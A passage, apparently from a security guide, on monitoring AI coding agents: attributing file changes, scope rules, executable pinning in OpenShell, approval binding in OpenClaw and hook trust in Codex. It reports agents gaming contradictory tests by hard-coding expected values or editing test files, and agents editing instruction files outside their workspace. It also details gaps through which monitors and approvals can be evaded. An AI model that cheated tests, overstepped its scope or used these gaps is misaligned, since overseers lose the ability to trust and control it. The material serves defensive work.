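Their harness tries to supply the missing information by making the model state the purpose of every shell command. The model must label each command with one of seven types, such as "collect information" or "lasting change", and write a reason of at least 20 characters. After the command runs, the harness compares the type with what happened to the files. If the model declared the command read-only and a file changed, the declaration was false.

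The experiment used programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two openly available models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. The file comparison contradicted the declared type in only three of those 49. The models disclosed the cheating in their written reasons in 44, including those three. One model wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests.

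The comparison found so little partly because of where the cheating took place. In 33 of the 49 runs, the agent tailored its own code to the faulty test, in a file it was supposed to edit and with an editing tool for which the harness itself assigns the type. In the other 16 runs, the agent changed the test file, which a simple rule protecting test files would flag. But in four tasks the test file was too broken to run, so changing it may have been a legitimate repair.

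The 90% disclosure rate is weak evidence of how a compromised agent would behave, because these models cheated openly and an agent with something to hide could give a plausible reason.

### Finding out what made the change

Knowing the source of a change narrows the possible explanations. An edit through a built-in tool is the easy case, since the harness performs it. For a shell command, the harness can use the times at which it took hashes. Suppose it hashes the workspace before `npm test` (S₀), after it (S₁), and again just before the next tool call (S₂):

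- A difference between S₀ and S₁ arose while the tests were running. The test command probably caused it, but the user may have saved a file at the same time.
- A difference between S₁ and S₂ arose while no tool call was in progress. It came from the user, another program, or a process that the test command left running in the background.

A harness that reuses S₁, the snapshot taken after one call, as the baseline for the next call saves one scan, but it wrongly attributes any changes made between the two calls to the second one.

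Timing cannot distinguish the test command from the programs it starts, so the monitor needs the operating system's record of which process wrote the file. Each process has a parent, so a monitor in the kernel can trace a write from, for example, a dependency's build script to `npm`, then to the shell and the harness. The trace has to start early, because a child process can outlive its parent and lose the visible link. This monitoring usually requires administrator rights and produces much more data than a list of changed files. It also identifies only the program, so an edit made with an approved editor produces the same process tree whether the edit was wanted or injected instructions led the model to make it.

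Users and agents often work on the same files. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a published collection of real coding sessions and found changes by the user in 59.0% of them. Formatters and file-syncing programs can also change files. A monitor that blames the agent for every difference would therefore often be wrong.

Some harnesses protect the user's edits with a read-before-write rule. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* blocks an agent from overwriting an existing file unless the agent has read the whole file during the session. The agent can still bypass this rule through the shell.

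An agent may not notice when someone else changes its files. Tan and colleagues tested nine models on 200 bug-fixing tasks. When an agent reached the relevant code, the test system inserted an edit that conflicted with the correct fix, along with a message from a simulated user. The edits changed seven lines on average, and the system tried to insert each one up to three times. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. When models failed tasks they had solved without interference, the conflicting code was still there at the end of 63.3% of those runs.

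Interruption alone doesn't explain the drop. Harmless edits changed the average result of seven models by only 0.1 points. Four models also received the conflicting edits without a message announcing them, and lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points. Three of the four did worse with the message than without it.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, and the two strongest lost less than two points on the main set of tasks. On 25 longer tasks, however, those two lost 8 and 10 points. An agent may keep a harmful change that it has read and been told about, so a monitor should send its reports to the user as well as the agent. (YoloFS, the filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, also lets agents inspect the effects of their own commands.)

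### Rules based on file class and task scope

Neither the contents nor the source of a change is enough to tell whether it was expected, so practical rules rely on what kind of file changed and what the user asked for.

Prempti's default rules are mostly of the first kind. They deny access to credentials, system configuration and `.env` files, and ask about or record access outside the project directory. Other rules cover git hooks, the agent's own hooks, and attempts to switch off the agent's sandbox. Bobadilla and colleagues let the operator list protected files, and their harness flags any change to those files, whatever its declared purpose. It does not block the change, because an agent may have a good reason to edit a protected file, such as correcting a wrong test.

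Rules about task scope check changes against the request. After each benchmark run, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* finds the changes by comparing the final files with the original project. It marks a run if the agent created, updated or deleted a file without being asked to, but ignores cache files created by running programs and temporary files that the agent cleaned up.

If a user asks an agent to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a change to `auth.ts` is expected. A change to `auth.test.ts` is worth checking, because the agent could have made the tests pass by weakening them. A new entry in `package.json` might be part of a sensible fix. A new file in `.github/workflows/` has no obvious connection to the request.

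Outside a benchmark, users seldom list every file that a task may touch, and a bug in one file often has its cause in another, so a strict scope rule would flag many correct fixes. Asking the agent to list the files in advance helps with honest mistakes, but a compromised agent could ask for a wide scope. These limits, too, should therefore come from the user or from protected settings.

### How false alarms outnumber real ones

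Even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when harmful changes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 400 file changes over some period and 2 of them are harmful. The monitor flags both, along with 5% of the ordinary changes. In general, with n changes, h of them harmful, a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f:

true alarms = t × h = 1 × 2 = 2

false alarms = f × (n − h) = 0.05 × 398 ≈ 20

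The user receives about 22 alerts, and only one in eleven is real. After ten harmless alerts in a row, many people would stop reading them carefully. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, or one false alarm for every 199 ordinary changes.

Restricting strict alerts to rarely edited files is easier than building such an accurate detector. Suppose that only 10 of the 400 changes affect hooks, workflows, editor tasks and agent instructions. The results then depend on where the harmful changes are:

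| Rule | Location of the 2 harmful changes | Alerts | Harmful changes found | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 5% of ordinary changes in all files | Anywhere | about 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Flag every change to rarely edited files | Both in those files | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Flag 5% of ordinary changes, in rarely edited files only | Both in those files | about 2.4 | 2 | 83% |
| Flag every change to rarely edited files | One there, one in source code | 10 | 1 | 10% |

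The first and third rows assume a detector that recognizes every harmful change, which is optimistic. The second row needs no such detector, because the user reviews the changes and has ten to check instead of 22. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a back door in `auth.ts` produces no strict alert, so finding it depends on tests and code review.

The calculation also assumes that agents seldom edit these files for harmless reasons, but Kepler gives reason to doubt this. In one of Wu's series of runs with a GPT model, the agents rewrote the instruction file, `AGENTS.md`, in all 26 workspaces, shortening it from 14,844 to about 14,092 bytes, mainly by removing articles and other small words. Wu attributes this to agents saving space in their context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. No rule prohibited the edits, and Wu did not consider them an integrity violation.

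A strict rule for instruction files would have raised at least 26 alerts about these agents, none caused by an attack. The alerts would still have been worth reading, because in two cases the agent also rewrote the `AGENTS.md` at the top of the repository, outside its workspace. Wu found and reversed both changes. If a change expected to be rare turns out to be common, making the file read-only is better than repeatedly asking someone to approve the change.

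### Responding to a change

The possible responses to a change are to log it, ask the user, pause the agent, block the action or restore the file. Which ones are available depends on when the monitor detects the change.

Logging is enough for most source edits and generated files. It is also a sensible way to start. CNCF recommends running Prempti for a few sessions in a mode that records its verdicts without enforcing them, then adjusting the rules to fit what the agent does.

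Asking the user to approve a change works best before an edit, when the harness can show exactly what will change. In the June 2026 version of Codex, a user can accept a proposed file change once, accept such changes for the session, decline, or cancel. Before a shell command runs, the user may have only the command's text to judge by.

Pausing the agent suits changes that the monitor discovers after a step. If `npm test` has added a git hook, the harness can hold the next tool call until someone has looked at the hook. It must also stop any background processes, which would otherwise keep running. For strictly protected files, the monitor should fail closed by treating a comparison it cannot finish as a suspicious change.

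Blocking a change requires a check before it takes effect. Prempti can deny a tool call, and the harness by Bobadilla and colleagues can refuse a command that the model declared read-only if the command appears from its text to modify files. Claude Code's `ConfigChange` hook, as of November 2026, runs after a settings file has changed but can stop the running session from adopting the new settings. When it does, neither the user nor the model gets a message, and only the debug log records the block. The hook cannot block changes to policies that an administrator has set.

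After an unexpected overwrite during a build, StepSecurity recommends a security review or a return to a safe earlier version. Restoring files automatically is riskier in a shared workspace, where the monitor may mistake the user's edit for the agent's. In the example above, restoring every file that the 5% rule flagged would undo about 20 legitimate changes to reverse 2 harmful ones.

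## Pinning executables on first use

A pin can stop an altered program before it does harm, but the checker needs a stored hash to compare against. With trust on first use, the checker records the hash of the first version it checks, so no one has to prepare a hash in advance.

### How SSH uses it

The best-known example is SSH, a protocol from 1995 for logging in to remote machines. Each server has a private key and a public key, and it sends the public key to clients that connect. When a user connects for the first time, the OpenSSH client can't verify that the public key belongs to the right server, so it displays the key's fingerprint and prompts the user to confirm. If the user accepts, the client adds the key to a file called `known_hosts`. On later connections, it compares the server's key with the stored one and, by default, refuses to connect if they differ. With the setting `accept-new`,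 the client stores new keys without a prompt but still rejects changed ones.

Once the client has stored the server's real key, it refuses an attacker's key, but an attacker who intercepts the first connection can present a false key that the client stores as genuine. The user can prevent this by checking the fingerprint with the server's administrator, although the prompt is easy to accept without doing so.

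An SSH client that accepts a server's key without verifying it takes a risk on the first connection, but the saved key can then protect later connections for years. The same method is less useful for programs on an agent's machine. A server's key identifies the server and stays the same when the administrator updates its software, but a program's hash changes with every update. Mismatches are therefore more common for programs, and most are harmless.

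The attacker is also in a better position than with SSH. Exploiting a first SSH connection requires control of the network at the right time, but hostile code that an agent runs (case 3) is already on the same machine as the programs it might replace, and it may run before their first use. Sandboxes are also often short-lived, and each new one starts without pins. Ten new sandboxes a day, each with six programs that use the network, produce 60 first uses a day.

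### How OpenShell checks a connection

OpenShell is an open-source program from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex in sandboxes. In late November 2026, NVIDIA listed 0.1.7 as the latest version. A sandboxed program can connect to the internet only through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The proxy refuses any connection that the policy does not allow.

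According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, a policy's `network_policies` section declares which programs can reach which destinations. An example policy in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets the download tool `/usr/bin/curl` reach `api.example.com` on port 443.

Suppose an agent runs on Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript. The agent starts a shell, and the shell starts `curl`. The steps below follow the November 2026 version of NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The finer details come from *Sandbox Architecture*, a design document for the spring 2026 version, and may since have changed.

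1. `curl` asks for a connection to `api.example.com` on port 443.
2. OpenShell's trusted boundary, the part that contains the agent, identifies the executable. In the spring design, the proxy found the connection in Linux's table of open connections, worked out which process owned it, and asked the kernel which file that process was running. Here the answer is `/usr/bin/curl`.
3. The boundary identifies the executable's ancestors, the programs that led to its being started. Here they are `/usr/bin/bash` and `/usr/bin/node`. The spring design followed the chain back to the sandbox's first process, or for at most 64 levels.
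4. OpenShell compares the SHA-256 hash of each path that could authorize access with its pin. If a path has no pin yet, OpenShell stores the hash it has just observed. If the hash differs from an existing pin, OpenShell refuses the connection.
5. OpenShell looks for a policy rule that matches the destination, the port and the program. The program in the rule can be `curl` itself or one of its ancestors.
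6. OpenShell allows or refuses the connection. In the spring design, a refused program received the reply "403 Forbidden", and the log recorded the destination, the program, its ancestors and the reason.

OpenShell refuses the connection if evidence about a program's identity is missing or contradictory. On systems other than Linux, the spring design also refused every connection that needed an identity check, because it couldn't identify programs there.

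This pin controls only network access, not whether a program may run. If a test command overwrites `tools/format`, the altered program can still start, read the workspace and damage files. OpenShell would only refuse its connections, which is still useful because a rollback cannot undo a data leak.

Rules that match ancestors need care. If a rule names `/usr/bin/node` and the agent runs on Node.js, every command the agent starts has an authorized ancestor. A dependency's build script could then reach the same destination as the agent. A rule for `curl` also covers anything `curl` starts, but `curl` usually starts no other programs. NVIDIA recommends listing only the specific programs or launchers that need each destination.

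Hashing large programs for every connection would be slow. At 1 GiB per second, a 100 MB executable takes about a tenth of a second to hash, or about 50 seconds over 500 connections. The spring design therefore stored each file's size, timestamps, device number and inode number alongside the hash, and recomputed the hash only if one of those values had changed.

This shortcut is stronger than the size-and-time filter that many file monitors use, because its timestamps include the change time. Linux updates the change time whenever a file's contents or attributes change, and ordinary programs can't set it to a value of their choice, as they can with the modification time. The network monitor *pktscope-core 0.2.0* uses the weaker combination of path, size and modification time to decide when to check a program again.

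### What changed between spring and November 2026

For a script, the kernel in step 2 identifies the program that runs it, not the script itself. *Sandbox Architecture* gives the example of `/usr/local/bin/claude`, a script that begins with an instruction to run it with Node.js. The kernel reports `/usr/bin/node` as the executable, and the script's path appears only on the command line, the text used to start the process.

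In May 2026, NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* described a proxy that read the command line to find such scripts. According to *Sandbox Architecture*, the proxy passed the paths it found to the policy engine along with the executable and its ancestors. NVIDIA's description of the command-line check was the same on June 25 but had changed by November. Command-line paths now help people diagnose a decision but never authorize access.

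The new rule relies on better evidence than the command line. Whoever starts a process chooses its command line, so a path there doesn't prove which code is running. However, a policy can no longer use a script's path to tell one Node.js script from another. It can name either Node.js, which covers all of them, or a separate launcher if there is one.

Two other changes affect what the pin covers:

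| | Spring 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to AI models | Requests to the internal address `inference.local` skipped the program and policy checks | The policy must allow both the model provider's address and the program that calls it |
| Where OpenShell decides | A supervisor inside each sandbox | A supervisor that receives requests from the sandbox over a private channel |

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* gives the spring supervisor's location and calls it the local security boundary. Routing model requests separately meant the agent never received the real access key. The November version keeps that protection by giving the agent a placeholder, which OpenShell replaces with the real key only for approved addresses.

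### A program replaced after or before its first use

Suppose the policy lets `/sandbox/bin/fetch`, a small program in the workspace, reach `api.example.com`. The genuine version has hash A. During the session, a malicious build script replaces it with a version that has hash B. Whether the pin helps depends on when the replacement happens.

| Time | Replaced after first use | Replaced before first use |
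|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The sandbox starts with no pins | The sandbox starts with no pins |
| 10:02 | | The build script replaces version A with version B |
| 10:05 | Version A asks for a connection. OpenShell pins A and allows it | Version B asks for a connection. OpenShell pins B and allows it |
| 10:20 | The build script replaces version A with version B | The user notices and restores version A |
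| 10:25 | Version B asks for a connection. B does not match the pin, so OpenShell refuses | Version A asks for a connection. A does not match the pin, so OpenShell refuses |

In the middle column, the pin works as intended, although version B can still run and use local files. In the right-hand column, the malicious version has network access for 15 minutes or more, and the pin then blocks the repaired program. OpenShell cannot distinguish these situations because the second version differs from the first in both cases.

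In the spring design, "first use" meant the first time a program appeared in a connection request, either as the program making the request or as one of its ancestors. A program could run offline for hours without being pinned, which left more time to replace it than "first use" suggests.

An operator can shorten that time by making each listed program attempt a connection before the agent starts. In the spring design, hashing came before the policy check, so even a refused attempt would pin the program. This protects programs that exist when the sandbox starts, but not those the agent installs later, because their first version may already be malicious.

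OpenShell makes system directories such as `/usr` read-only by default, so the agent should never be able to replace `/usr/bin/curl`, and the pin is a second safeguard. A pin matters more for programs in directories that the agent can write to, but those programs are also the easiest to replace before their first use.

### What a matching hash leaves open

The largest limit concerns interpreters, programs that read and run code from other files. Python, Node.js and the shell are all interpreters, and their hashes stay the same whatever script they run. Many development tools are themselves scripts. The package installer `npm`, for example, is written in JavaScript and runs on Node.js. A policy that lets Node.js reach the npm package registry therefore allows much more than installing packages:

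| Command | Executable that OpenShell identifies | Hash matches the pin? | Can reach the registry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm install` | `/usr/bin/node` | Yes | Yes |
| `npm test`, with tests in JavaScript | `/usr/bin/node` | Yes | Yes |
| `node report.js`, a script the agent has just written | `/usr/bin/node` | Yes | Yes |

The user wanted only the first of these to have access. Pinning the interpreter does not distinguish one from another, so the remaining options are to grant permission only to the exact script or to limit what all three can do at the destination.

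OpenShell supports such limits, but by default a program with access to a destination can send it any web request. With the setting `protocol: rest`, the proxy checks individual requests, and `access: read-only` limits them to types meant for reading. The proxy only logs violations and still forwards the requests unless the operator also sets `enforcement: enforce`. A read-only rule makes leaks harder but doesn't rule them out, because a read request can still carry some data in its address.

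Compiled programs also depend on other files. On most Linux systems, much of `curl`'s networking code is in a shared library, `libcurl`. Replacing the library changes what `curl` does but not the hash of `/usr/bin/curl`. `curl` also reads default options from a file in the user's home directory, and an editor may load dozens of plug-ins, each of which can run code. A pin on the main executable can't cover these files, but the file monitoring described earlier can.

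Policies can also match programs by pattern. In OpenShell's patterns, `*` stands for one part of a path and `**` for any number of directories. This is useful when a program's location varies, for example between Python virtual environments (separate sets of Python packages for different projects). But each extra path that a pattern matches is another program with permission:

| Pattern | Programs with permission | Effect on the check |
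|---|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/curl` | One | OpenShell checks a known program and a known destination |
| `/sandbox/.vscode-server/**` | Every program in the editor's directory, including later additions | A new program has no pin, so OpenShell accepts its first version |
| `/**` | Every program | Only the destination still limits access |

The editor pattern is one of NVIDIA's examples of access for a whole directory. Editors install new components often, so a policy that listed every file would have to change at each update. The pattern avoids this, but OpenShell then lets through any new program in the directory, whether or not the editor put it there. The convenience justifies that risk if the destination only serves public downloads, but not if it accepts uploads.

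### Updates and re-pinning

A legitimate update produces the same mismatch as an attack. If the agent upgrades a tool mid-session, the new version can still run but can't connect. An agent that mistakes this for a network fault may reinstall the tool. Installing the latest version doesn't fix the mismatch, but reinstalling the original usually does because it restores the same bytes.

A similar-looking refusal occurs when the policy has no rule for a program, and the operator has to add one. NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* describes how to export the profile that holds the rules, add the missing destination or program, check the profile for errors and load it again. This can't fix a mismatch, because the rule already exists and the executable has changed.

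The November 2026 instructions for a mismatch after a deliberate update are to restart the sandbox runtime. The new runtime then pins the version it finds. *Sandbox Architecture* describes the pins as a table in memory that OpenShell creates at startup, so in that design a restart would discard every pin, not just the outdated one.

Suppose the policy lists eight programs and the user has updated one of them. After the restart, the runtime pins all eight again, each on its next first use. If hostile code has altered one of the other seven and that program hasn't tried to connect since, the change is still undetected. The old runtime would have refused the program because its pin didn't match, but the new one accepts it. A restart after a crash has the same effect, without anyone deciding to trust the new files.

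Re-pinning therefore needs its own check. A careful procedure would be:

1. Confirm from the log that the cause was a changed program and not a missing rule.
2. Find the update that explains the change. If nobody requested one, investigate before going further.
3. Hash the new file and compare the result with a value from outside the sandbox, such as the publisher's signed list or a clean installation of the same version.
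4. Do the same for every other program in the policy.
5. Restart the runtime, and have the listed programs connect once before the agent resumes.

Step 4 takes little time if the policy lists eight programs, but it is hardly practical for a pattern that matches hundreds. An alternative is to put the update into the image, the template from which OpenShell creates the sandbox, and start a new sandbox. The programs then come from a known source, and any changes made outside the workspace in the old sandbox are gone.

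The agent should not be able to carry out this procedure by itself. If a harness restarted the runtime after every mismatch, the pin would only briefly delay an altered program, which would pass on its second attempt.

### Stronger starting points

Trust on first use has no outside evidence about what the first version should be. Other methods get that evidence from the person who built the system, the program's publisher or the operating system's package manager, but they all take more work to set up.

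#### Hashes fixed in advance

The simplest improvement is to record the hashes while building the image, before any agent runs. The checker then already has a pin at first use and can refuse version B at 10:05 in the example. NVIDIA does this for NemoClaw, a package for running assistants on OpenShell. As of version 0.0.85, NVIDIA pins NemoClaw's OpenShell files and supervisor image to identities reviewed beforehand.

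Pinning requires maintenance because every new release needs a new hash, and the hash is only useful if somebody has reviewed the release. The source of the hash also matters, because if the installer downloads the program and its hash from the same server, an attacker who controls the server can replace both.

#### Publisher signatures

The publisher digitally signs each release with a private key, and the user's machine checks the signature with the matching public key. As with an SSH server, the key stays the same when the software changes, so a new version with a valid signature passes without re-pinning. This removes most of the harmless mismatches.

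NVIDIA's *Verify release artifacts* illustrates the difference for another product, Fleet Intelligence. Each release includes a list of SHA-256 hashes and a signature for the list. The Linux installer compares the download with the list, so it can detect a damaged file but can't prove who published it. The user has to verify the signature separately to confirm the publisher, because the installer doesn't check it.

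According to the same documentation, Linux has no universal system for signing programs, whereas macOS has one built in. *pktscope-core 0.2.0* identifies a program on macOS by its code signature, which includes identifiers for the program and the developer, and on other systems by its SHA-256 hash.

A signature check also accepts more files than a hash check does. It normally accepts every version the publisher has signed, including old ones with known security flaws, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who steals the signing key or tampers with the publisher's build. Programs that the agent compiles in the workspace have no publisher's signature.

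#### Allowlists from the package database

Red Hat's fapolicyd is a Linux service that controls which files programs may open or run. It builds its list of trusted files largely from the package manager's database, which already holds a hash for each installed file. Administrators can add other files. The list is updated when the package manager installs an update, so routine updates cause no mismatches.

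Unlike OpenShell's pin, fapolicyd can stop a program from starting. It can also apply rules to shared libraries and to scripts in languages such as Python, which covers part of what an executable's hash misses. In Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, it does not compare file contents unless the administrator turns on hash checking, which slows file access.

Such a list works poorly for an agent's workspace, because much of a coding agent's work is writing new programs. If the agent compiles `main.c` and tries to run the result, a strict rule blocks it because no package contains that program. Trusting the whole workspace lets the program run, but it also lets anything that hostile code writes there run. fapolicyd therefore suits the system's own tools better than the project's files.

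#### IMA and fs-verity

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files before the kernel runs them or loads them as libraries. It can add the hashes to a log protected by a security chip, so that another machine can later check what ran. It can also block a file that does not match a hash or signature stored with it.

A signature is better than a stored hash for pinning executables. When a program legitimately writes to a file that has only a stored hash, IMA can update the hash to match, so the hash protects mainly against changes made while the system was off. A signature isn't updated this way, so any later change to the file makes it fail the check until someone with the private key signs it again.

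IMA covers libraries but can miss scripts run through an interpreter. If a user runs `python3 task.py`, the kernel starts Python, and Python then reads the script like any other file. IMA checks the script only if the IMA policy includes files that programs read. Since version 6.14, released in 2025, Linux has also let an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow a script to run, but the interpreter has to request this check.

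The other feature, fs-verity, protects individual files on certain filesystems, including ext4 and Btrfs. Turning it on makes the file's contents permanently read-only and builds a Merkle tree from them. In nono's tree the leaves represent whole files, whereas here they represent blocks of one file, usually 4 KiB each. A 100 MiB program has 25,600 blocks. Each 4 KiB block of the tree holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the levels need:

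25,600 / 128 = 200 blocks

200 / 128 ≈ 1.6, rounded up to 2 blocks

2 / 128, rounded up to 1 block

The tree has 203 blocks and adds about 0.8% to the file's size. The kernel checks each block of the file against the tree when reading it from the disk. A checker can get the file's overall fingerprint immediately instead of hashing 100 MiB, and the contents can't change between that check and their use. But fs-verity doesn't stop anyone from deleting the file and putting another in its place, so IMA or some other program still has to compare the fingerprint with an expected value.

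Both features require an administrator to manage keys or expected values, and a mistake in an IMA policy can prevent a machine from starting properly. That effort makes sense for a company running hundreds of identical sandboxes, but rarely for one developer's laptop.

The methods differ most in how they treat early replacements, updates and code outside the main executable:

| Method | Refuses a program replaced before first use? | Accepts a genuine update without manual work? | Covers libraries and scripts? |
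|---|---|---|---|
| Trust on first use | No | No | No |
| Hashes fixed in the image | Yes, for listed programs | No | Only those on the list |
| Publisher signatures | Yes, for signed programs | Yes | Only if the checker verifies them too |
| fapolicyd with hash checking | Yes, if its rules require trusted files | Yes, through the package manager | Libraries, and scripts in some languages |
| IMA with signatures | Yes | Yes, if the update is signed | Libraries, and scripts if the policy includes them |
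| fs-verity | Only if something else checks the fingerprint | No | Each file on which someone turned it on |

An agent's sandbox can combine these methods. Usually only a few programs have network access or credentials, and most of them come with the image, so fixed hashes or signatures are practical for them. Trust on first use can cover the tools that a project installs later, which should preferably have access only to public downloads. An interpreter matches its pin whatever code it runs, so its protection comes mostly from the rules about destinations and requests.

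## Tying approvals to the exact script, hook or setting

A user's approval, like a pinned interpreter, can fail to cover changes to the script being run. Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 scripts/report.py`. The user reads the script, sees that it prints a table of test results, and approves the command. Later, something changes the script so that it also uploads the workspace. The command and the hash of `python3` are still the same, so a harness that checks only those will run the changed script under the old approval.

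To prevent this, the harness can record the script's hash with the approval and check before each run that the hash still matches. Hooks, instruction files, descriptions of external tools and whole project folders raise the same problem, because their contents can change while their names stay the same.

### The check-to-use gap

A harness that compares hashes can still run the wrong file. It might hash `report.py` and then start Python, which opens the file by its path 50 milliseconds later. If a background process replaces the file during this check-to-use gap, Python runs the replacement even though the check passed. Security advisories usually call this flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU.

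The gap is much longer when a person has to approve the command. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users message through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, keeps an approval request open for 30 minutes by default. A second check just before launch shortens the gap to milliseconds but doesn't close it, because the check and the launch each look up the path and may find different files.

The general remedy is to look up the file only once. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle that keeps referring to that file, even if someone puts another file at the same path. The documentation for envseal, which stores secrets such as access keys and supplies them to approved programs, describes one version of this remedy. In version 0.3.9, envseal hashes a program when the user approves it and again whenever it is about to give the program a secret. On Linux, its functions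 can hash the open file, and envseal then starts the program from that same open file.

A handle protects against replacing the file but not against overwriting it. Anyone with write permission can still alter the bytes between the hash and the launch. A protected copy, stored where the agent's account cannot write, closes that gap too:

| What the harness checks and runs | Another file replaces the original after the check | Someone overwrites the original after the check |
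|---|---|---|
| The path, looked up twice | The new file runs | The altered file runs |
| One open file | The approved version runs | The altered file can run |
| A protected copy | The approved version runs | The approved version runs |

For a script, the harness also has to make the interpreter read the open file or the copy, since the interpreter would otherwise look up the original path. If the harness uses a copy, a script that loads `helpers.py` from its own directory won't find it unless the harness copies that file too.

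### How OpenClaw binds an approval

OpenClaw ties each approval to a particular command and the files it runs. The steps below follow OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* as of late 2026 and apply to a command on the machine that runs the gateway, OpenClaw's main process. Suppose the agent asks to run `timeout 60 python3 scripts/report.py`, where `timeout` stops the script after 60 seconds.

1. Record the context. OpenClaw stores the exact arguments, the working directory and the environment variables (named settings that programs receive when they start).
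2. Identify the executables. OpenClaw finds the file behind each program in the chain, here `/usr/bin/timeout` and `/usr/bin/python3`. It records the real path of each one. If an executable is writable, OpenClaw also records a hash of its contents.
3. Identify the script. OpenClaw looks for the one local file that the interpreter will run, here `scripts/report.py`, and takes a snapshot of it.
4. Refuse unclear cases. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one such file, it denies the command.
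5. Get a decision from the user or, in one mode, from an automatic reviewer.
6. Check again before launch. OpenClaw denies the command if an executable or the script has changed.

An approval can identify a protected executable by its path alone, because the agent shouldn't be able to replace the file. But the program's name must still lead to that path when the command runs. The system finds `python3` by searching a list of directories in order, so a new program with that name in an earlier directory would run instead. OpenClaw treats this as a change and denies the command.

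The script is harder to cover fully. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, from version 2026.6.9, describes file binding as best effort and says that it doesn't model everything an interpreter might load. In the example, the effect of a change during the wait for approval depends on which file it affects:

| Change during the wait | What happens |
|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/python3` gives way to another `python3` earlier in the search list | OpenClaw denies the command |
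| The agent edits `scripts/report.py` | OpenClaw denies the command |
| The agent edits `scripts/helpers.py`, which the script imports | The script runs with the new code |
| The agent edits a data file that the script reads | The script runs with the new data |

The last two rows follow from tying the approval to a single script file. An approval is therefore most informative when the script is short and imports only installed libraries that the agent can't change.

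Refusing unclear cases is inconvenient. OpenClaw's examples of what it can't bind include commands that a project defines in `package.json`, such as `npm test`. A user who requires approvals can't simply approve `npm test`, although it was the first command in the short session described earlier. OpenClaw suggests a sandbox, a separate machine, or an explicit decision to trust such commands more broadly. That seems better than showing an approval prompt that appears to cover the tests but covers only the command's name.

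A permanent approval is a weaker guarantee than approval for a single run. When a user chooses "allow always", OpenClaw can add an entry to an allowlist. In version 2026.6.9, the documented fields of an entry include a pattern for the executable's path and an optional pattern for the arguments, but no content hash. An entry for `python3` with the argument `safe.py` therefore identifies the script only by name, and still matches if the contents of `safe.py` change. Users who want every new version checked can approve such scripts one run at a time.

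The automatic reviewer has stricter limits than a person. If OpenClaw can't identify every executable in the chain, it skips the reviewer and asks the user, provided its other checks succeed. It does the same for login shells, which run startup files that the binding doesn't cover. This prevents one model from approving another's request on incomplete evidence, but the user may not have better evidence. For example, someone who approves a login shell from a phone probably won't inspect its startup files first.

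#### Approvals for another machine

OpenClaw can also run commands on paired machines, called nodes. The node prepares a plan containing the command and its context, and the gateway stores the plan with the approval request. If the caller later changes the command, directory, agent or session, the gateway rejects the run as a mismatch.

This remote plan covers fewer executables than a local approval. It includes the directly named executable and one script, but not every program that a shell command might start. Identity checks for those inner programs begin only when the approved command reaches the node, so they can't detect a substitution made before then, according to OpenClaw's documentation. Users can reduce this risk by asking for direct commands instead of shell wrappers and by responding promptly to approval requests.

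#### What earlier versions left out

Three advisories from March 2026 report that earlier versions could run a different executable or script from the one the user had approved. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) lists version 2026.3.1 as the fix for executables, and GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) lists 2026.3.8 as the fix for scripts. The developers' first fix for scripts, on March 7, covered shell scripts and a small set of interpreters. A review the next day found that it missed two JavaScript runtimes, which the developers added on March 9.

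Other script runners were still missing from the list. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, version 2026.3.11 extended the list and introduced the rule in step 4. Before that rule, an unfamiliar runner skipped the final check, but OpenClaw now fails closed. This default matters more than the list, which will always lag behind new runners.

Even if the agent is compromised, the binding guarantees that the user's decision applies to the recorded command and script. The user may still approve a harmful script, since the agent can request it openly and call it a cleanup task. OpenClaw therefore presents approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution. An approved command can change any file that the machine's permissions or the sandbox allow it to.

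### What hook trust covers

Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) prompt the user separately about hooks, which are commands that a harness runs at set points, such as the start of a session. Hooks can run without the model requesting them, which makes them useful for safety checks but also attractive to attackers.

Codex requires users to review and trust the exact definition of each hook. OpenAI says Codex stores this trust against the definition's hash and skips new or changed hooks until the user reviews them. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that Codex added the hashing in version 0.129.0 and a full review screen at startup in 0.131.0. Administrator-managed hooks are exempt because they are already trusted under company policy.

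Gemini CLI records a fingerprint of each project hook. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, if a hook's name or command changes, for example after the user downloads a colleague's edits, Gemini CLI treats it as a new, untrusted hook and warns the user before running it.

A hook's definition is usually a few lines of settings, and the code it runs is in a separate script. OpenAI's sample hooks run Python files from the project's `.codex/hooks/` directory, and Google's sample runs `.gemini/hooks/security.sh`. An agent that can write to those directories can change what a hook does without changing its definition.

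The evidence that Codex's hash leaves out the script is fairly strong up to the summer of 2026. The text-editor add-on sidekick 0.7.0, which protects unsaved work, reproduces the hash calculation, and its developer checked the results against Codex 0.133.0. The hashed fields include the event, the matcher (a pattern that selects which tool calls trigger the hook), the command text and the timeout, but not the script's contents. Datadog Security Labs also found that the approval doesn't cover the files a hook definition refers to. A diagram from that research, *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, lists the tested version as 0.143.0.

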